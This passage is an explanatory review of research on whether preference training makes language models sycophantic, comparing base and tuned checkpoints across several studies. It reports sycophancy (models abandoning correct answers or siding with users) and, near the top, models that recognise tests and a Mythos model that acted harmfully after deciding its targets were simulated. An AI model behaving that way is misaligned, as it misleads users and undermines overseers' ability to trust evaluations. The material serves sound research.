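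This argument rests on how base models work, and measurements could overturn it. The figures for Mythos 5.2 and the other recent systems concern finished models. In principle, researchers could run a similar internal examination on a base checkpoint of an open model. They could also give a base model and its tuned version the same situation in two wordings, one like a test and one like ordinary correspondence, and see which model's answers change more. OpenAI's comparison with real use has no equivalent for a base model, since hardly anyone uses one as an assistant.

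Whether models suspected they were being tested is probably a minor concern for those of 2022. They were far less capable than current models, and much less had been written about testing chatbots when they were pretrained. The concern becomes serious when researchers repeat the early experiments on current models and treat the results as a continuation of the same trend. If more models then say they would accept shutdown, the cause might be safer training, better learning of the expected answer, or a greater ability to recognize tests.

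Bad conduct in a test isn't harmless just because the model suspects it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that an earlier Mythos model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people its actions targeted were simulated. The model frequently went ahead even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed.

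## Did RLHF make language models sycophantic?

Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger language models agree with users more, and that the amount of RLHF makes little difference. Researchers have retested this claim more often than any other from the early studies, and have variously blamed pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They disagree partly because they use "sycophancy" for two behaviors. Base models already lean towards a claim made in the prompt. Dropping a correct answer because the user objects comes mostly from later training, and in open models whose training stages are published, it already appears after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training can make sycophancy worse, depending on the data.

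### The same test at two companies

In the 2022 test, a user gives a short biography, states an opinion and asks whether the model agrees with a related claim. For example, a researcher named Mark rejects the view that work on interpreting black-box models is on the wrong track, then asks whether most of it is. A model that picks "Disagree" has sided with him. Other questions concern philosophy and politics. A model that ignored the user's opinion would match it about half the time.

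In Anthropic's results, agreement with the user rose steeply with model size, even among the base models. This surprised some readers because the prompt contains almost no information about the assistant whose answer a base model must write. One person's opinion is weak evidence of what a stranger will reply, so a good predictor should assign substantial probability to both answers. Others replied that people on many websites mostly agree with each other, so strong agreement could be the right prediction for the text Anthropic had used.

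An independent researcher then put a few hundred of the questions about language research to OpenAI's models:

| Model | Training after pretraining | Sided with the user |
|---|---|---|
| curie | None | 48% |
| davinci | None | 49% |
| code-davinci-002 | None | 57% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | SFT | 53% |
| text-davinci-001 | Fine-tuning on top-rated answers | 60% |
| text-davinci-002 | Fine-tuning on top-rated answers | 95% |
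| text-davinci-003 | RLHF | 93% |

In a more careful rerun in 2023, davinci and its replacement, davinci-002, each scored about 54 percent. Someone at OpenAI reported 56.7 percent for the base version of GPT-4, a far more capable model. OpenAI's base models thus showed little sycophancy, and it did not increase steeply with size.

Commenters proposed several reasons for the difference between the companies. Anthropic's format ended with the words "I believe the best answer is", which the rerun had left out. Adding them raised davinci's score from 53.7 to 56.7 percent and lowered davinci-002's from 53.5 to 52.6, so the ending was not the cause. Counting questions instead of averaging probabilities also made little difference. Context distillation was not the cause either, because Anthropic's zero-step models had not been through it. The pretraining data are still the most likely explanation,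 but neither company has published them. A preference for one answer letter could also have hidden some influence of the user's opinion in the OpenAI scores.

The table is just as hard to explain by blaming RLHF. text-davinci-002 scored 95 percent without RLHF, and text-davinci-003 scored 93 percent with it. text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 had the same kind of fine-tuning, yet their scores are 35 points apart. The researcher suspected that OpenAI had used different human feedback for the newer models. That is plausible, though text-davinci-002 also started from a newer base model.

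### Why suspicion fell on preferences

According to Yao and colleagues, Wei and colleagues found that base versions of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters or more were sycophantic, that sycophancy grew with model size, and that instruction tuning increased it further. Instruction tuning is supervised, so this increase also happened without RLHF.

According to Yao and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five finished assistants. They also found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people had chosen in Anthropic's preference data. Both people and preference models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. This is good evidence that human comparisons can reward sycophancy. But the assistants had already been tuned when they were tested, so the results can't show how much of the sycophancy was there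 before tuning.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* works out mathematically when such a reward would change a model's behavior. If reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reaches its ideal end point, the trained model's probability for an answer is

p_trained(answer) ∝ p_start(answer) · e^(β·r)

where r is the preference model's score and β is the strength of the optimization, which is 1 divided by the weight on the KL penalty. Suppose that every sycophantic answer to a prompt scores d points more than every other answer. Training then multiplies the odds of a sycophantic answer by e^(β·d). With β and d both equal to 1, a model that was sycophantic 20 percent of the time becomes so 40 percent of the time, while one that started at 1 percent only reaches 2.7 percent. The same preference data can therefore do a lot of harm to one starting model and very little to another.

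Comparing average scores isn't always enough to predict whether RLHF will increase or reduce sycophancy. Suppose, in another invented example, that honest answers all score 1, while nine in ten sycophantic answers score 0 and the tenth is charming enough to score 4. Sycophantic answers are worse on average, at 0.4, and weak optimization (β = 0.1) lowers their share slightly, from 20 percent to 19. Strong optimization (β = 1) raises it to 37 percent, because it favors the rare high scorers much more heavily. Two studies using the same preference model could thus reach opposite conclusions if one optimized weakly and the other strongly. Rejection sampling behaves similarly as the number of drafts grows.

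In the paper's experiments, preference models often scored agreement higher, and behavior drifted in every setup tested. The mechanism is therefore real, but only comparisons between training stages can show how much it contributed to a particular chatbot's sycophancy.

### How far a claim moves an answer

Most tests of sycophancy on factual questions count how often a model changes its answer. This mixes up how strongly the user's claim influences the model with how firmly the model held its answer in the first place. Yao and colleagues separate the two on multiple-choice questions. They read off the probabilities of the answer letters with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and define

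gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with the suggestion

A flip occurs when the suggested answer becomes the model's top choice, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap. In the following invented example, the suggestion moves the tuned model twice as far, but only the base model changes its answer:

| | Base | Tuned |
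|---|---|---|
| Probability of own answer | 60% | 97% |
| Probability of suggested answer | 20% | 1% |
| Gap without the suggestion | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| Push | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Gap with the suggestion | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| Flip | Yes | No |

Counting how often a model changes its answer would make the tuned model look free of sycophancy when it was only more confident. The same confidence also makes it less likely to give up a wrong answer when the user is right.

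Yao and colleagues measured all three quantities in 13 checkpoints from five lineages of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For Olmo 2 and Tülu 3 (an open recipe that starts from the Llama 3.1 base model), they had separate checkpoints for SFT, DPO and the final release. Post-training made the lead of a model's top answer over its second choice 2 to 20 times as large. Accuracy rose by up to 17 points on one of the four question sets and changed by only a few points on the others. A suggestion moved a given model by broadly similar amounts whether its lead was large or small, so whether the answer changed depended mostly on the size of the lead. The tuned models changed their answers less often than their base models, even though suggestions did not move them any less.

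Every base model also gave some sources more weight than others. A professor's claim influenced the model more than the same claim from a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and confident wording usually had more influence than hesitant wording. The researchers checked ten such comparisons in five pairs of base and released models on four question sets. The difference went in the same direction in the base and released versions in 196 of 200 cases, so the ranking of sources evidently comes from pretraining.

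Some of this apparent deference is a response to an option merely being mentioned. A sentence that only mentions an option ("One of the listed options is B") had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. In base models, attributing the suggestion to a professor or the user raised the natural log-odds of the suggested answer by only about one unit more, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. Post-training raised this extra effect to between two and four units in Olmo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it roughly unchanged in the Llama 3.1 models. Later training therefore gave the user's opinion more influence in three families, although a count of flipped answers would have suggested the opposite.

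The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 at 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 at up to 72 billion on one question set. A user's opinion moved the large base models about as far as the small ones, and the large ones gave relatively more weight to the professor. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2022 finding that sycophancy grew with model size. However, these questions were factual. Political questions have no correct answer for a model to rely on, so a small push may be enough to determine its response.

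### Base models that hardly ever flip

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, found nearly the opposite on flips, although four of their five model families also appear in the study by Yao and colleagues. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions and counted correct answers that changed to the option the cue favored. Four of the five base models produced less than 4 percent as many flips as their tuned versions. In Olmo 2, the share of known answers that flipped rose from 5.3 percent in the base model to 57.7 percent after SFT.

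Those totals pool seven kinds of cue, and only one is a user stating an opinion. Another inserts worked examples with wrong answers, and a third inserts a fake earlier reply in which the model seems to have already chosen the wrong option. The finished Olmo 2 followed the fake reply about 99 percent of the time. That is a serious weakness, but it isn't sycophancy, because the model is sticking to what appears to be its own answer.

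Gupta and colleagues gave base and tuned models identical prompts, which is a good control for wording, but the prompts may not have suited both equally well. A base model that favored one letter regardless of the prompt would count as resistant to the cue, because the cue could never change its answer. Differences in format and cues probably explain much of the conflict with Yao and colleagues' findings, but nobody has tested this by running both sets of prompts on the same checkpoints.

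Qwen2.5 was the exception among the base models, flipping more often than its tuned version. Gupta and colleagues point out that its developers used earlier chat models to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it. They can't test whether this explains the result, but using chat models this way is an example of assistant training leaking into a base model.

The models' internal states make the two studies easier to reconcile. Gupta and colleagues looked for signs of each cue inside the four resistant base models and found clear signs only of the user's suggested answer. Base models seem to represent the fact that somebody has proposed an answer, even in a setup where they seldom adopt it.

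Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found an internal direction for sycophancy in Olmo 3 after 0.22 percent of pretraining. Adding that early direction to the finished model's internal state still made it more sycophantic. They also found a direction for evil just as early, and a model that has read a lot of fiction can write both villains and flatterers. The sycophancy direction shows that the model can represent a flatterer, but it doesn't measure how often the model acts like one unprompted, so it doesn't prove that sycophancy comes from pretraining.

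### Giving way when the user objects

Yao and colleagues also sent messages after the model had answered. The mildest objection was "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which offers neither a reason nor another answer. The three base models that could take this test mostly kept their answers, and almost never gave way on the fifth of questions where they were surest. The released models dropped more than half of their loosely held correct answers and between 6 and 52 percent of their firmest ones. At every level of certainty, each tuned model gave way more often than its base model.

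Sycophancy was already present after SFT. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint was sycophantic most often, and DPO reduced the rate. In Olmo 2, the rate rose at every stage.

Replying "I think the answer is B" had a stronger effect. Tuned models followed that sentence on 12 to 52 percent of questions when it came before the question and on 61 to 100 percent when it came as a reply. Olmo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers. Qwen2.5's released model was an exception and kept about three quarters of its firmest answers. But the Llama 3.1 base model also switched on about half of the questions, regardless of how sure it had been. The claim that post-training introduces this behavior is therefore better supported for bare objections than for objections that name an alternative.

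The evidence from base models is also thin. Only three of the four were usable, because Olmo 2 stopped answering with a letter, and those three were run in a chat template from their tuned versions. A base model may keep its answer because it tends to repeat earlier text, without processing the second message as a challenge. Matching the questions by certainty, as Yao and colleagues did, doesn't rule this out.

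One apparent counterexample may involve mislabeled models. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, found that a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion dropped 40.7 and 51.7 percent of their correct answers after a similar objection. Yao and colleagues cite these as base models. But Genadi and colleagues use "baseline" for a model whose internal state they haven't altered, and in their sample dialogue the model replies "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies", which sounds much more like a chat model. If the models were tuned, their results agree with those of Yao and colleagues.

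Yao and colleagues argue that much of the older disagreement arose because studies measured two different behaviors. Studies by Anthropic in 2022 and by Wei and colleagues put the user's view in the prompt and found sycophancy in base models, while studies of pushback in conversation found that sycophancy grew with tuning. This argument is convincing, but it can't explain why Anthropic's base models sided with the user and OpenAI's hardly did, because both results come from the same test, which put the user's opinion in the prompt.

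### What each training stage adds

The most direct challenge to the usual account is *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which tested the published stages of Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B on three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model changes a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question into a wrong one when the answer is disputed. The second benchmark uses the opinion questions from 2022, which the models answered in their own words. ELEPHANT scores personal advice for what its designers call social sycophancy, such as validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a doubtful premise.

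Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Broken down by model, the changes at that stage were:

| Model | SycEval | Opinions | ELEPHANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | +3.3 | +2.2 | +4.0 |
| Tülu 3 | −5.8 | +7.2 | −0.8 |
| SmolLM3 | −5.4 | 0.0 | −2.4 |

Three of the four increases came from Olmo 3, whose score rose on every benchmark. The four-of-nine result is therefore less random than it sounds, and may reflect something particular to Olmo 3's preference data.

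Yang and colleagues also report that SFT checkpoints already had at least 85 percent of the final model's score in every case, and conclude that sycophancy is largely in place by then. The ratio is a poor way to show this. Its lowest value comes from Olmo 3 on the opinion questions, where SFT scored 79.6 percent and the final model 93.5. By the same measure, the base model already had 77 percent of the final score, and a model that ignored the user completely would have had 53 percent. It is more informative to look at the points that each stage added on the opinion questions:

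| Model | Base score | Up to SFT | Preference training | Last stage | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 71.6 | +8.0 | +2.2 | +11.7 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 | 72.1 | +12.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 | 93.5 |
| SmolLM3 | 71.4 | +20.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 91.7 |

In Olmo 3, sycophancy rose 21.9 points after pretraining. SFT accounted for 8.0 of those points, and more than half came from the last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Preference training therefore didn't cause most of the increase, but sycophancy wasn't mostly in place after SFT either. It isn't obvious why rewarding verifiable answers would make a model side with people's political views. In Tülu 3, preference training accounted for a third of the gain. Only SmolLM3 fits the headline claim well, and most of its increase came during mid-training, before SFT.

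All three base scores are above 70 percent, well above the 48 to 57 percent of OpenAI's base models and closer to what Anthropic reported. Newer base models may have been trained on more chatbot conversations. The test had also changed. A language model now judged free-form answers, and the researchers discarded any without a clear stance.

### Old problems with the base models

Comparisons with the base models have several familiar confounds. Tuned models received chat templates, while base models received plain text. In SycEval, a base model's prompt contained the question, the model's first answer and the user's rebuttal, and ended with "Revised Answer:". Text under that heading usually gives a different answer, and the tuned models got no such hint. All three base models scored higher for sycophancy on SycEval than their SFT versions, and Olmo 3's base model dropped 78.4 percent of its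 correct answers. The heading may be a large part of why these results differ from those of Yao and colleagues, who found base models very reluctant to give way.

SycEval is also a harsher test than asking "Are you sure?". Its rebuttals include a specific wrong answer, and some support it with invented expertise or a made-up journal article. Half of them come before the question, when the model has no earlier answer to defend. The benchmark therefore combines the two kinds of sycophancy that Yao and colleagues distinguish into one score. It also counts changed answers, which penalises base models, whose answers change easily.

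On ELEPHANT, the base models often wrote text that was incoherent or didn't address the user. Yang and colleagues removed such answers, which left between 15 and 48 percent of the base models' output, but over 90 percent for most later checkpoints. Olmo 3's base model validated the user's feelings in 26 percent of all its answers to open-ended questions, but in 47 percent of those that passed the filter. SFT raised the figure to 84 percent either way, so the increase was 58 points without the filter and 37 with it. People who answered the same questions validated the user 19 percent of the time.

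In another part of ELEPHANT, models judged whether a person in a dispute was in the wrong. Olmo 3's base model absolved the person in 99.7 percent of cases where the online community had blamed them, and SmolLM3's did so in 0.2 percent. Yang and colleagues recognize that each model was writing the same label almost every time, and they leave this measure out of their averages. The gap is therefore not evidence that one model is more sycophantic than the other.

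These problems don't affect comparisons between SFT and preference-trained checkpoints, because both use the same chat format and produce coherent answers. The evidence that preference training added little sycophancy in most cases is therefore stronger than the evidence about how sycophantic the models were at the start.

However, this finding concerns a different kind of preference training. These open models were trained with DPO or a similar method, mostly on answers written by language models and often using preferences that also came from language models. The early studies used reinforcement learning and human comparisons. The closest thing to direct evidence about human feedback is still from April 2025, when OpenAI traced the flattery of a GPT-4o update to overtraining on users' reactions.

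### Preference data without any flattery in it

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect of preference training in Olmo 3. The researchers asked it 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study could answer, then challenged each answer with 11 objections, none of which named an alternative. Olmo 3 gave way 12 percent of the time after SFT and 32 percent after DPO, and the rate stayed about the same after reinforcement learning.

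The same two checkpoints differ by only 3.3 points on SycEval. Both results go in the same direction, and the effect sizes probably differ because the tests do. SycEval's rebuttals already changed the SFT model's answers on 60 percent of questions, which left less room for an increase than the other test's milder objections did. Both studies also found that Tülu 3 gave way slightly less often after DPO, as did a separate test by Yao and colleagues.

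Blank and colleagues found an explanation for the difference between the families. In half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the preferred answer came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The large model is better at most things, but it is also 22.5 times as likely to give way to an objection. DPO trains a model towards the preferred answers and away from the rejected ones, and Olmo 3 apparently picked up the large model's tendency to give way along with its strengths. When the researchers trained only on such pairs, the rate of giving way reached 35 percent. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, it fell to 0.6 percent.

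They then repeated the training with 15 pairs of teacher models. If s_C is how often the preferred teacher gives way and s_R how often the rejected one does, log(s_C / s_R) explained 76 percent of the variation in how often the trained model gave way. Six other methods that learn from pairs or from good and bad examples had an effect at least as large as DPO's. Supervised training on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase. Tülu 3 had learned from a varied pool of models, and when the researchers replaced its preference data with pairs from the two Qwen3 models, it gave way more than twice as often.

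This is strong evidence that preference training can cause sycophancy, because the researchers changed the data and kept the rest of the training the same. But the sycophancy didn't come from raters rewarding agreement, which is the usual explanation. Only 11 conversations in the preference dataset had a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in. Preferred answers endorsed the user's view 5.9 percent of the time, and rejected answers did so 6.4 percent of the time. When only one of the two answers accepted a false premise, that answer was preferred in just 10.6 percent of cases. A developer who searched the data for flattery would have found nothing wrong, and removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples didn't help.

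The result also reveals a gap in another part of Yang and colleagues' argument. They measured how strongly each training example activates an internal direction for sycophancy and found that SFT data scored about as high as preference data on average. Since SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples, they inferred that it exposes a model to more sycophancy. But DPO trains a model on the difference between two answers, so adding up the scores of individual examples can miss what the model learns. In their own figures, preferred answers score higher than rejected ones in all three families.

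Blank and colleagues studied only student models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their stage comparison starts at SFT, so it does not show how sycophantic the models were before then. Developers can easily try their remedy, which is to take both answers in a pair from models that defer to users about equally often.

RLHF may also have contributed indirectly to the apparent effect of SFT, as it can through pretraining data. Yang and colleagues note that advanced chatbots, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote a sizable part of the SFT data for these open models. As a first check, the researchers scored a Stanford dataset of human preferences for the same internal direction, and it scored lower than both the SFT data and the preference data of all three families.
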